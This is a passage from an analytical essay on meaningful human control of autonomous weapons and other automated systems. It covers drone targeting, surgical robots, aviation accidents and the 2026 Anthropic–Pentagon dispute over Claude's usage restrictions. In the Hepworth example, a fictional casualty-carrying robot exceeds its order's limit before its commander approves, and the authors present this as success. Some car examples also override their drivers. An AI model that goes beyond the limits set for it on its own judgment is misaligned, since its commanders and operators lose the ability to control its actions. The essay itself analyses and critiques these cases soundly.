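He contrasts war with chess, in which the board, the pieces and the rules stay the same. In war, how much harm is proportionate depends partly on the stakes of the particular battle, which can change while the weapon is in the air. He suggests that Israeli targeting systems in Gaza have applied a crude numerical version of proportionality, which allowed an attack on one suspected terrorist to put tens of civilians at extreme risk. If so, people chose that number, and a human who used it to approve each strike would have done no better.

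Wood agrees that machines don't make moral decisions, which is why he wants people to make them before launch. If a commander has rightly judged that every tank in the square is a lawful target, the weapon only has to recognise tanks. This is reasonable as long as the commander's judgment stays correct. But if a crew decides to surrender after launch, their tank may be as loud and heavy as before, so the weapon may still recognise it as a target. Soldiers also rely on indirect signs such as uniforms to identify targets, but a soldier who sees a white flag can realise that the uniform no longer marks a lawful target.

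Some stand-ins are much better than others. A hostile radar signal is very close to what makes a radar worth attacking, but a rifle is a poor sign that its owner is a fighter where shepherds carry rifles. Miller's objection is therefore more convincing against weapons that target people than against those that target radars or missiles, though even a Harpy can't detect a clinic next to the radar.

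Miller thinks unpredictability reduces control without necessarily removing it, but he would still prohibit weapons that nobody can override. He finds it very difficult to see why anyone would design such a weapon when they could include an override.

### A "ban in disguise"?

Wood accuses some supporters of meaningful human control of proposing a "ban in disguise". If control requires a human to direct each attack, no off-the-loop weapon can be under control, however carefully its users limit it. Almost everybody agrees that people should have meaningful control over weapons, but they may not realize that, under this definition, they are agreeing to a ban.

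He adds that the requirement would rule out some missile defences that hardly anyone objects to. It might also, if read strictly, rule out a weapon that releases several warheads over an area, because nobody can foresee the exact conditions when the warheads separate. Lawyers use "attack" more broadly, and may count a large operation with many strikes as one attack.

The word "disguise" is unfair to Human Rights Watch, which openly asks for a ban, as Wood acknowledges. And a requirement isn't mistaken just because some weapons can't meet it. If there are good reasons for a human to decide each attack, respecting them means giving up off-the-loop weapons, and Wood needs to show that the reasons are bad or that the loss would be too great.

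Missile defences suggest that the rule needs exceptions. Its supporters can respond by narrowing it. Asaro's reason for it, for example, concerns human lives, so it doesn't apply to shooting down a missile. According to Sari, the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, as well as those whose effects users can't adequately understand and predict. It would allow the rest, but restrict their targets, area, duration and situations of use. Those restrictions look a lot like Wood's own.

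Sari finds a different implicit ban in the Red Cross's position that only humans may make the legal assessments. Under that position, every autonomous weapon would be illegal if verification can't be complete until the weapon has found its target and no human is involved by then. Some lawyers accept this conclusion, but the Red Cross doesn't, so Sari thinks it should allow machines to make some of the assessments. The Red Cross could instead insist that people verify the whole area before launch, but this would be realistic only for small areas and short periods.

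### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian officers and drone experts believe that human operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, *New York Times*).

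Most of the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that this drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers in the drones. These weren't encrypted, so experts could examine the stored terrain images and target-recognition code.

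Reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones, and Nvidia confirmed the computers' identity from photographs. But Meduza points out that the article doesn't include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. There is good evidence that Russia was testing drones that choose their own final targets, but somewhat less public evidence about this drone.

It is also unclear whether the software's choice of target caused the deaths. Kramer writes that the drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station, and The Insider reports that it failed to get round a nearby building. A drone simply flying to a set of coordinates might have hit the same wall.

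People seem to have chosen petrol stations as targets, whatever the software chose. *Ukrainian Intel Warns of Russian Campaign to Target Frontline Civilian Logistics* (Chiu, 2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence said later that month that Russian drone units had specific orders to hit petrol stations, trucks, buses and cars. RFE/RL's *Russia Targets Ukrainian Gas Stations With Drone Strikes* (2026) reports that a different model of drone, the Geran-2, destroyed more than 150 petrol stations in three months.

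Supporters of a human decision on each attack can say that nobody could see Bubynets running and turn the drone away. Schwarz and Dorsey treat the strike as a sign that armies are moving towards weapons without meaningful human control. An operator might have spared her, but might also have carried on with the attack if ordered to hit petrol stations.

On Wood's account, the people who launched the drone probably controlled it, because they chose the place and the type of target. They used that control to attack what appears to have been a civilian site. Wood assumes that the people who set the limits act in good faith, and limiting where a drone can attack doesn't protect civilians if the chosen place is a working petrol station.

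Sari would ask who had verified that this station was a military objective. Software that recognises propane tanks can't verify this, because a tank that supplies an army may look just like one that supplies commuters. Miller would consider the shape of a propane tank a particularly bad stand-in, because it leaves out everyone standing nearby. Both objections seem right, but the strike is a poor test of whether careful limits can work, because there is no sign that anyone set these limits to protect civilians.

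Miller asks why anyone would build a weapon without an override. One possible answer is that an enemy can jam a radio link, and Kramer reports that drone pilots in Ukraine have become prime targets. Armies therefore have a strong reason to do without radio links and pilots, whether or not the limits they set in advance are good enough.

### When limits can be enough

Limits set in advance work best where the facts behind them are likely to stay true, even if the surroundings are moving fast. A warship's gun may face missiles arriving at high speed, but if no airliners or friendly aircraft are nearby, nothing is likely to appear that would change the decision to fire. The facts are less likely to hold on a quiet village street, because a single child coming out of a house can make an attack wrong.

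The time that the weapon spends alone matters because small chances add up. Suppose the chance that a civilian vehicle enters the search area in any ten minutes is p, and that each ten minutes is independent of the others. The chance that at least one enters during n such periods is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance is about 6% over one hour and 30% over six. A commander could lower it by choosing a quieter area or setting the weapon to switch off sooner. In an area where p is only 0.1%, the chance over six hours would be about 4%.

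How much of this risk is acceptable depends on how bad a mistake would be. Hitting a decoy wastes some money, but hitting a tractor probably kills the driver. Miller's list of relevant factors includes the size of the explosive charge, the weapon's range and the distance to civilians. More controversially, he includes what the war is about, so a country fighting for its existence might be justified in accepting more risk. He would prohibit nuclear-armed autonomous weapons, and it is hard to think of limits on time and place that would make one acceptable. Even a small charge can do enormous harm if it lands on the wrong side of a tense border. Schwarz and Dorsey warn that a sensor error could turn a crisis into a war.

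By these standards, a commander might reasonably send the anti-tank weapon over the abandoned plain for twenty minutes, after checking that the plain was abandoned. Over farmland at harvest time, somebody needs to look at each vehicle before the weapon fires, with a clear enough picture and enough time to tell a combine harvester from a tank. If the army can't arrange that, it should use a different weapon.

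## How is control divided among designers, deployers and operators?

A soldier can look at each vehicle before an anti-tank weapon fires only if designers provide a clear enough picture and a commander gives the soldier few enough weapons to watch. Several writers conclude that designers, deployers and operators share control, but they mean different things by this.

### A pilot who can't see the target

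In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argues that any analysis of human control should centre on how armies actually choose and attack targets. Her best example, from the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), is a piloted F-16, rather than a robot, attacking a military compound with GPS-guided bombs. The pilot flies the aircraft and releases the bombs, so is about as firmly "in the loop" as anyone could be.

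*Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) goes through a later version of the example step by step. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of likely civilian harm, the recommended weapons, the points to aim at and a weather forecast. The night is overcast, with heavy rain. The aircraft's computer already holds the target's position, so "finding" the target just means flying to where the bombs can reach it.

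To identify the compound, the pilot relies on the instruments and on checks others made during planning, rather than on sight. Legal and military experts have already approved the attack, and the pilot can't see through the clouds to improve on their estimate of civilian harm. The pilot accepts the computer's suggested release time, and the bombs steer themselves. Troops on the ground may have to find out what the bombs hit.

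Umbrello concludes that the pilot's control isn't meaningful, and that people should ask instead whether the military as an organisation controls the attack. Horowitz and Scharre would disagree, since they count a pilot who relies wholly on instruments as having meaningful control. The pilot can refuse to release the bombs, but has no independent information that would give a reason to refuse.

The example is good evidence that a human at the trigger adds little when the planners hold all the information, but weaker evidence that the planners themselves have enough control. They chose a fixed target, a building, but if families visited the compound that evening, neither the planners nor the pilot would know. A similar Dutch view holds that commanders exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call this view overly permissive and doubt that any single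 formula could suit every weapon and every use of it.

### Joining planning to engineering

Umbrello accepts much of Ekelhof's account but thinks that planning can't secure control if the weapon doesn't do what the planners expect. He therefore combines the account with the tracking and tracing conditions, which he applies to the weapon's design. Planners tell designers what the weapon is for and what rules it must respect, and designers make it predictable enough for planners to judge whether it suits a mission. He wants the people who plan attacks to sit on the design teams.

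Suppose a weapon kills civilians inside the area its planners chose. If the number is within what they had accepted, Umbrello traces the deaths to the planners' decision. If the weapon kills far more, he calls it "recalcitrant", and investigators should ask whether its designers made it responsive enough to the planners' intentions. A failure could also occur when the designers build exactly what the planners requested, but the planners requested the wrong thing because they didn't know what the sensors could miss. Joint design teams seem a sensible way to catch that kind of mistake.

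Umbrello also argues that even full autonomy is unproblematic when planning and design are both in order. This is too strong, and he admits an exception for ground robots. They meet changing situations close to people, even inside the area planned for them, so planning may not be enough. He hopes designers can make these robots responsive to a very wide range of their commanders' moral reasons, but designers find this kind of responsiveness hardest to demonstrate. His conclusion is most convincing for aircraft that attack fixed targets, because the pilot already had little to do.

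### Trabucco's three stages

Trabucco divides a weapon's life into design, command and operation, and finds human judgment in each. She points out in Just Security that designers' choices of training data and screen layout help determine whether anyone can use the weapon lawfully. She wants lawyers to work with the designers from the start, because otherwise engineers will settle legal questions without meaning to.

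Besides deciding how to use the weapon, commanders oversee training, maintenance and updates. They need to know how the weapon is likely to fail and in what conditions, but Trabucco doesn't expect them to write code, any more than she expects them to know the physics of a bullet. Operators can authorise adjustments to the weapon while it is in use.

She gives operators the smallest share of control, at least in some respects, and thinks a commander's restrictions can have more effect than a last-minute intervention. But she still treats operators as a separate safeguard, whereas the pilot Ekelhof describes mostly carries out other people's decisions.

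Winter (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, asks for a solid chain of command, fixed mission parameters, a defined area, a way to deactivate the weapon, and operators who can anticipate its effects. Winter still considers it safest to keep the weapon under an operator's direct control at all times. That may be right for an operator with enough time and information, but designers and commanders largely determine whether the operator has them.

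### How the shares depend on each other

Designers determine what an operator can see and stop. In her essay for the Modern War Institute, Trabucco imagines a screen that shows a 95% probability that a target is an enemy. Another screen could emphasise the 5% probability that it isn't, in which case the strike would probably kill civilians. The two screens give the same information, but an operator might approve the strike on one and refuse it on the other. If so, the screen's designer has influenced the decision, perhaps without knowing it.

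Deployers determine whether the designers' assumptions hold, including those about the operator. Suppose that each drone in a group needs its operator's attention 10% of the time, at random moments. If the operator has two drones, then when one needs attention, there is a 10% chance that the other does too. If the operator has ten, the chance that at least one of the other nine does is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. A commander who assigns ten drones to one person therefore makes the override button much less useful, even though the button itself works equally well.

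Operators also affect designers and deployers, because they are often the first to notice a false assumption. If a weapon keeps mistaking tractors for tanks, an operator can protect nearby farmers by canceling each attack. But unless the operator also reports the mistakes, the designers won't correct them, and the next unit's operator may be less attentive.

### Choosing a pattern of control

Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that workable policies need a careful taxonomy of the ways people can control military AI. One attempt comes from van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, who describe five patterns and what each one demands of people:

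1. One person controls the robot in real time, as with a small reconnaissance drone. This person needs an accurate picture of the robot's surroundings.
2. A team controls the robot in real time. The real Reaper has a pilot and a sensor operator, often with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. Each may know only part of the situation, but together they must know all of it.
3. Somebody gives the robot precise instructions beforehand, and has to foresee every morally important situation it may meet.
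4. Somebody gives the robot a goal and lets it choose the actions. This person has to foresee the situations and also understand how the robot will behave in them.
5. People and robots work as a team, like two soldiers and two robot dogs searching a house. The people need good grounds for trusting the robots. In 2025, van Diggelen and colleagues thought AI wasn't yet capable enough for this.

The paper doesn't claim that its list of five is complete. There are 27 possible combinations of what people control, when they control it and who does so, with three options for each. Lane assistance in a car falls outside the five because the driver and the car steer together in real time.

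The method is to choose a pattern whose demands people can meet. If an enemy may jam the radio, real-time control won't work. A very fast task, a need for radio silence or a large number of robots also favours the patterns further down the list. High stakes, unpredictable surroundings and a wish to know who is responsible favour those near the top, since van Diggelen and colleagues expect it to get harder to tell who is responsible further down.

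For the third pattern, they imagine somebody who programs a drone to photograph a village at low altitude along a route that avoids its sacred buildings. If a funeral procession crosses the route, no instruction covers it, and the programmer may have lost control. Designers can make such situations easier to foresee. The Harpy's flying time is limited, for instance, so its users have to predict conditions only for that period.

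In war, radio jamming and unpredictable surroundings often occur together. The method then favours both ends of the list, so an army may have no suitable pattern to choose. Van Diggelen and colleagues hope that human-machine teams will eventually combine the advantages of both ends. Until then, the sensible choice may be to send people instead of robots, or to send neither.

### Including the people further away

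Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, offers a more general method, intended for any autonomous system. Calvert drew its nine principles from the literature on weapons, cars and healthcare and from related ideas about human oversight, after consulting six experts on which ideas to include. Two are the tracking and tracing conditions. Others include treating the machine and its surroundings as one system, evaluating it as well as designing it, involving everyone with a stake in it, and making clear who does what when a human and a machine work together.

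Calvert distinguishes "proximal" people, who act close to the robot's operation, from "distal" people, such as designers and regulators. Distal people can still change how the robot behaves after its release, by updating the software or retraining the users. Waymo did this when it took its cars off the freeways. Users and machines that learn can also improve with experience, though a machine that teaches itself may start to behave in ways its designers did not test.

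Calvert also calls for redundancy, so that a remote supervisor, for example, can take over if the user and the machine together lose control. Earlier theories of meaningful human control didn't include redundancy, which is surprising given how much engineers rely on it.

To apply the principles, a team first lists the parts of the system. It then works out what people close to the machine and people further away can each do. Next it traces how each person's decisions reach the machine, checks that these people have the knowledge and ability they need, and looks for places that need a backup. Finally, it considers how well the machine follows human reasons and who could correct it if it doesn't.

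Calvert's method is a good way to find out that nobody is doing a necessary task. A hospital might discover that its supplier updates a robot's software every month but that nobody retrains the surgeons. However, Calvert's diagram also has arrows from society to governments and manufacturers, and an arrow shows only that influence is possible. Calvert illustrates the method with medical diagnosis but doesn't test it on a working system, so we don't yet know whether teams that follow it build safer machines.

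### Command instead of control?

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing control with command. They borrow from mission command, a military practice in which a commander explains what to achieve and why, sets limits, and lets subordinates decide how. They think constant supervision defeats the purpose of autonomy and depends on radio links that an enemy can attack. Devitt had already used the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a proposal modelled on the directives patients write about their future medical care.

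Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional robot vehicle that must carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes. The fastest is exposed to the enemy, and the best hidden is steep and slow. The commander chooses a partly covered route and orders the robot to put concealment before speed. The robot must report back if its exposure rises above normal limits. If leaving the route adds more than 5% to the journey time, it must notify the commander with a recommendation.

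On the way, the robot raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% to the journey. This is within its limits, so it only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The robot messages the commander, detects that the message hasn't got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves.

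Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success because the robot exceeded its limit to serve the commander's purpose. The order is less clear than they suggest. It required the robot to notify the commander but didn't say whether to wait for an answer. The robot had a backup procedure for failed messages, which somebody must have designed. So the commander's authority during the radio blackout depended on a designer's decision about what the robot should do when it got no reply.

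The example is also an easy one. If the journey normally takes 40 minutes, the detour exceeds the limit by 48 seconds. The commander would have more reason to object if the detour went through a crowded village and drew fire onto it, and approval halfway through wouldn't help the villagers.

Whether command replaces control depends on how control is defined. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship, in which an operator directly oversees the system and can intervene. If control includes any arrangement that lets people prevent unacceptable harm and answer for what the system does, good command is one way for a deployer to exercise it. Command is closest to van Diggelen and colleagues' fourth pattern, with some teamwork added, and requires similar foresight from the commander.

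Human subordinates also share their commander's training and know that they may face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a robot can't take part in mutual trust, and want commanders to rely instead on confidence gained by testing it. That seems reasonable for carrying casualties along a known track, but such confidence will be harder to achieve for orders that depend on a soldier's common sense.

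### A robot that sews

Calvert notes that surgical robots usually copy the movements of a surgeon's hands, so there is little doubt about who is in control. Such robots are at level 0 on the autonomy scale Calvert describes. A level 1 robot can constrain or correct the surgeon's movements, a level 2 robot carries out a task the surgeon has set, and a level 3 robot also works out how to do the task. A level 4 robot performs a whole operation under supervision, and a level 5 robot does so without supervision.

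Suppose a surgeon has removed a diseased piece of bowel, and the two ends must be sewn together. If the join leaks, the patient may die. A level 3 robot plans the stitches and places them while the surgeon watches.

| Decision | Who takes it | When | With what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| How hard the robot may pull the thread, and what it does if its camera fails | Designers | Years before | Tests on tissue and a study of possible faults |
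| Which operations to use it for, and which surgeons may supervise it | Hospital | Months before | The maker's test results and the hospital's own records |
| Whether to use it on this patient | Surgeon, with the patient's consent | Days before | Scans, medical history and the patient's wishes |
| Whether to accept the planned stitches | Surgeon | A minute before | A live view of the bowel with the plan drawn over it |
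| The exact angle and depth of each stitch | Robot, within the designers' limits | During the stitch | Camera and force sensor |
| Whether to stop the robot | Surgeon | Within seconds | The live view and a reading of the thread's tension |
| Whether the join is sound | Surgeon | Straight afterwards | A leak test |
| Whether to change or withdraw the robot | Designers and hospital | Weeks or months later | Records of leaks in many patients |

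The surgeon makes more of these decisions than anyone else, but some of them may be less useful than they look. If the needle goes through the tissue in two seconds and the surgeon needs three to notice a mistake and press the stop button, the surgeon can stop the next stitch but not the bad one. The designers could make the robot show where the needle will go and wait five seconds before each stitch. With 20 stitches, this would add less than two minutes to the operation, which seems worth it to let the surgeon stop a bad stitch in time.

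The hospital can undo this improvement by asking the surgeon to supervise two operations at once, because the five seconds may then pass while the surgeon is looking at the other patient.

The limit on the thread's tension can fail less visibly. Suppose the designers tested it only on healthy tissue, and the hospital, unaware of this, allows surgeons to use the robot on badly inflamed bowel. The thread may cut into the weakened tissue while the tension reading stays within the normal range. The patient then has a leak, even though the designers, the hospital and the surgeon all acted sensibly on what they knew.

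The designers, the hospital or the surgeon could each have prevented the harm with a little more information. The designers could have told the hospital which tissue they tested, or made the robot ask the surgeon about inflammation before starting. The surgeon probably saw that the bowel was inflamed but didn't know that this could affect how the robot performed.

### When everyone has some control and nobody has enough

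The surgical example supports the main objection to shared control, that partial control by several parties may not add up to meaningful control. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, argues that no single person understands or controls an autonomous weapon's decisions well enough to bear legal guilt for its unlawful acts. Trabucco does not claim that her stages add up to meaningful control.

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a case in which, they argue, neither the user nor the manufacturer makes the moral decision to attack. In the fictional 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, swarms of tiny drones hunt people from pictures of their faces. To make that decision, a user would have to know how the drones deal with bystanders, people who look alike and partly hidden faces, and is unlikely to know all this. Even if the user trusts the manufacturer and whoever certified the drones, Van Diggelen and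 colleagues say those people haven't made the decision either, because they are too far from the attack to know its circumstances.

Whether sharing control makes people safer depends largely on whether one party can prevent a harm alone or all of them are needed. Suppose designers, deployers and operators each do their part properly 95% of the time, independently of one another. If any one of them can prevent a certain harm alone, it happens only when all three fail, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If preventing it takes all three, they succeed with a probability of 0.95³, or about 86%, so they fail about one time in seven.

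The accounts of shared control rarely distinguish these cases, and "control at every stage" could describe either. Real failures also aren't independent. The designers' mistake about inflamed tissue misled the hospital and made the surgeon's tension reading useless, so the three apparent safeguards amounted to one.

Whether each person has the control they need for their part matters more than how many people have some control. The surgeon needs time to stop a stitch, and the hospital needs to know the limits of the designers' tests. People who never touch the machine may need something too. A cyclist at a junction can catch a human driver's eye to check that the driver has seen her, but she can check that a driverless car has detected her only if its designers provide a way to do so.

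This question isn't quite enough, because everyone can be well equipped for their own part while some harm is nobody's job to prevent. The people involved also need to name, for each serious harm they can foresee, somebody who could prevent it and would know when to act. For the leak, that could be the surgeon, once the robot prompts them about inflammation, but there may be no such person for the drones in *Slaughterbots*.

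In Trabucco's scenario, by contrast, the Reaper's planner, its operator and whoever decided what it would do if it received no answer could each have prevented the six deaths. Together they had plenty of control, but each may have been counting on the others to use it.

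## Whose decision should prevail when designer and operator disagree?

Dividing control among several people works well enough while they want the same thing. Suppose the designers of a surgical robot prevent its instruments from coming within five millimetres of a major artery. During one operation the artery is bleeding, and the surgeon needs to reach it to close it. If she can't lift the limit, the designers' decision stands, although they have never seen this patient. If she can lift it with a button, a tired surgeon can also press the button when nothing is bleeding, and the designers no longer control how close the instruments get.

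A limit that the operator can't lift transfers control from the operator to the designers. Designers can reduce the conflict, but someone still makes the final decision. The surgeon makes it if the robot only requires her to press a button twice, while a colleague makes it if the robot requires the colleague's agreement.

### Near and distant reasons

A driver may have several reasons for steering right, such as leaving the motorway, getting home, and being rested for work the next day. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arrange such reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. The driver's wish to turn now is very near, a plan to go home is more distant, and society's traffic rules are more distant still. Distant reasons are usually more complex, and they affect the car only through nearer ones.

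Only the order of the intentions matters, however long each takes to affect the robot. An instruction from Earth may take 14 minutes to reach a vehicle on Mars, but the intention to steer away from a crater is still closer to the vehicle's action than the plan for the journey.

Drivers typically hold the near reasons, and governments hold the distant ones. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, adds designers to the scale for automated vehicles. It treats the operational design domain as a distant reason, and an update that makes a car keep a larger gap as a somewhat nearer one.

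Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple way for a car to handle conflicts:

1. Respond to a near reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the nearest.

They test this with an imaginary dual-mode car, which either a person or software can drive. Lucy dislikes the software and drives herself home through thick fog. She doesn't see a wrecked car in her lane, so her car takes over and swerves round it. Her intention to go straight conflicts with her longer-term plan to get home safely, and the car acts on the plan. If a law banned manual driving, the same rules would keep her from taking the wheel at all.

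John's car is driving itself along the same road. It slows down so that he can help the victims, but he is tired and grabs the wheel to drive on. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to get out and help. The duty to rescue is a more distant reason than John's plan to go home.

These cases differ more than the rules suggest. Lucy's car blocks what she is doing for the sake of something she wants, and she would presumably be glad of it, whereas John's car puts the interests of strangers ahead of what he wants. Blocking John may be right, but it needs further justification. It might also go badly wrong if he were taking an injured child to hospital, because his reason for driving on would still be nearer than the general duty to stop, so the car would still block him.

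Distance is a poor guide to importance in other cases too. A carmaker's plan to reduce brake wear across its fleet is more distant than a driver's wish to brake hard for a cyclist, but the driver's wish should clearly prevail. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the two rules only as an example of a policy that favours safety over individual freedom. A different policy could favour the driver, and they leave policymakers to decide which reasons a system should follow.

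The scale is more useful for diagnosing what went wrong. The Tesla in the fatal 2016 crash would have braked if its driver had pressed the pedal, so it responded to his immediate intentions. But it didn't respond to his plan to arrive safely, because its sensors missed the lorry and it didn't slow to a stop after he ignored repeated warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes give a driver more control, if it makes the car respond better to what the driver ultimately wants.

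### What if the operator is mistaken?

Immediate intentions and long-term plans can both rest on mistakes, so Veluwenkamp wants robots to follow the facts that count for or against an action.

Suppose a farmer tells a robot to spray a field with a chemical that he wrongly believes is harmless. His intention to spray fits his plan to protect the crop, and he doesn't want to hurt anyone, so a robot that follows only his intentions has no conflict to resolve. But the chemical will poison his neighbour's well. On Veluwenkamp's view, this is a reason not to spray, even though the farmer doesn't know it.

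This view favours neither designers nor operators as such. The robot should do what the farmer wants if he is right about the chemical, and refuse if he is wrong. But a robot can rely only on its sensors, its designers' instructions, and what the operator tells it. Someone still has to decide which should take priority when they conflict, and that depends on who is more likely to be right.

### Two aircraft over Überlingen

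Airliners carry collision avoidance systems that warn crews of nearby aircraft and issue instructions to climb or descend. When two aircraft converge, their systems coordinate so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

Van den Hoven's rule that pilots should normally defer to the system allows exceptions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot on a collision course with an aircraft whose own pilot is obviously overriding the system.

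On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their collision avoidance system told them to climb, but they kept descending. The cargo crew also descended, following their own system's instruction. About half a minute later the planes collided, killing all 71 people on board, most of them children.

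The Russian crew would have survived if they had obeyed their collision-avoidance system. But German investigators also criticised the international, national and manufacturers' instructions about the system as incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller didn't know what the system had advised. The planes collided because one crew obeyed its system while the other obeyed the controller. The Russian jet would have passed above the cargo plane if both crews had obeyed their systems, and probably below it if both had followed the controller instead.

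Van den Hoven's exception would have been hard to apply. The cargo crew had a good reason to override their system, because the other plane was also descending, but they had very little time to discover this in the dark. After the accident, aviation authorities made clear that pilots should follow the system even if a controller tells them otherwise. Engineers later made the system better at reversing its advice when one aircraft goes the wrong way.

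The Überlingen collision supports giving the machine priority when several people have to coordinate within seconds. It also shows that everyone needs to know beforehand whether the machine or the human has priority.

### The 737 MAX

A collision avoidance system normally leaves the flying to the crew, but the Boeing 737 MAX had software, called MCAS, that moved the tailplane by itself. The plane's large engines tended to raise its nose in some manoeuvres, and Boeing added MCAS to push the nose back down. Boeing expected that MCAS would rarely act and that pilots would deal with any malfunction within seconds, using a procedure they already knew. It didn't describe the software in their manual.

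On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX indicated that the nose was far too high. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS, part of its flight-control software, used only one at a time, so it couldn't detect the error. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times while the pilots, whom nobody had told about the software, struggled to raise it. They eventually lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

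On the plane's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, switched off the motor that moved the tailplane, and landed safely. So pilots had an override, but it helped only those who worked out that they needed it.

Disclosure after the first crash wasn't enough either. By the time an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, Boeing had issued instructions about using the switches. The crew used them, but the plane was going so fast that they couldn't move the tailplane back by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An override has to leave operators with a practical way to do the job themselves.

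Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and doesn't act if their readings differ too much. It pushes the nose down only once each time the nose rises too far, and always gently enough that the pilots can counteract it with the control column. Boeing could have designed the software this way from the start, keeping the protection it wanted while leaving the final decision to the pilots.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

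Developers can also set limits by contract. For example, Anthropic's usage policy for the US Department of Defense forbade using its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic couldn't enforce these terms technically or directly see how the department used Claude.

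In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

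Anthropic argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that mistakes could have grave consequences. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the proposed restrictions came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The department objected to a supplier having a say in lawful operations. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum in which Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed out that Anthropic could alter the model and its guardrails. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation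 abroad, which made Michael doubt whether the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, takes the department's side on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects that commanders face uncertainty if the company reserves control over lawful uses of software they depend on.

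Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and she set aside one of two supply-chain designations. She noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also found it hard to reconcile a real fear of sabotage with Hegseth's threat, a few days before the designation, to use emergency powers to make Anthropic supply Claude.

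On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a law with a broader definition of risk. The majority held that Anthropic's motives didn't matter. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law wasn't meant for a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on the use of its product.

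On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear it. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reported that the department had prepared to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's products by October.

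The courts are considering what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, not whether a developer should have the last word on autonomous weapons. Both sides have a good argument on the second question. Anthropic knows in detail how Claude fails, but an army knows more about the battlefield and the risks of doing without the software. An elected government has a much stronger claim than a company to decide how its country fights. That authority doesn't make a model reliable, though, and a lawful use may still be dangerous.

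Claude's unpredictability supports both sides. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and gave this as a reason for the department to worry about depending on it. Anthropic had a similar reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

The timing of a developer's refusal also matters. If the two sides part before the army depends on the software, the army loses no control it already had. Once commanders rely on it, an unexpected change could leave them in a position a little like that of the Lion Air pilots. Unlike MCAS, which was left out of the pilots' manual, Anthropic's two restrictions were in its terms from the beginning. But a commander can't tell from written terms how the next version of a model will behave.

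### Who should have the last word?

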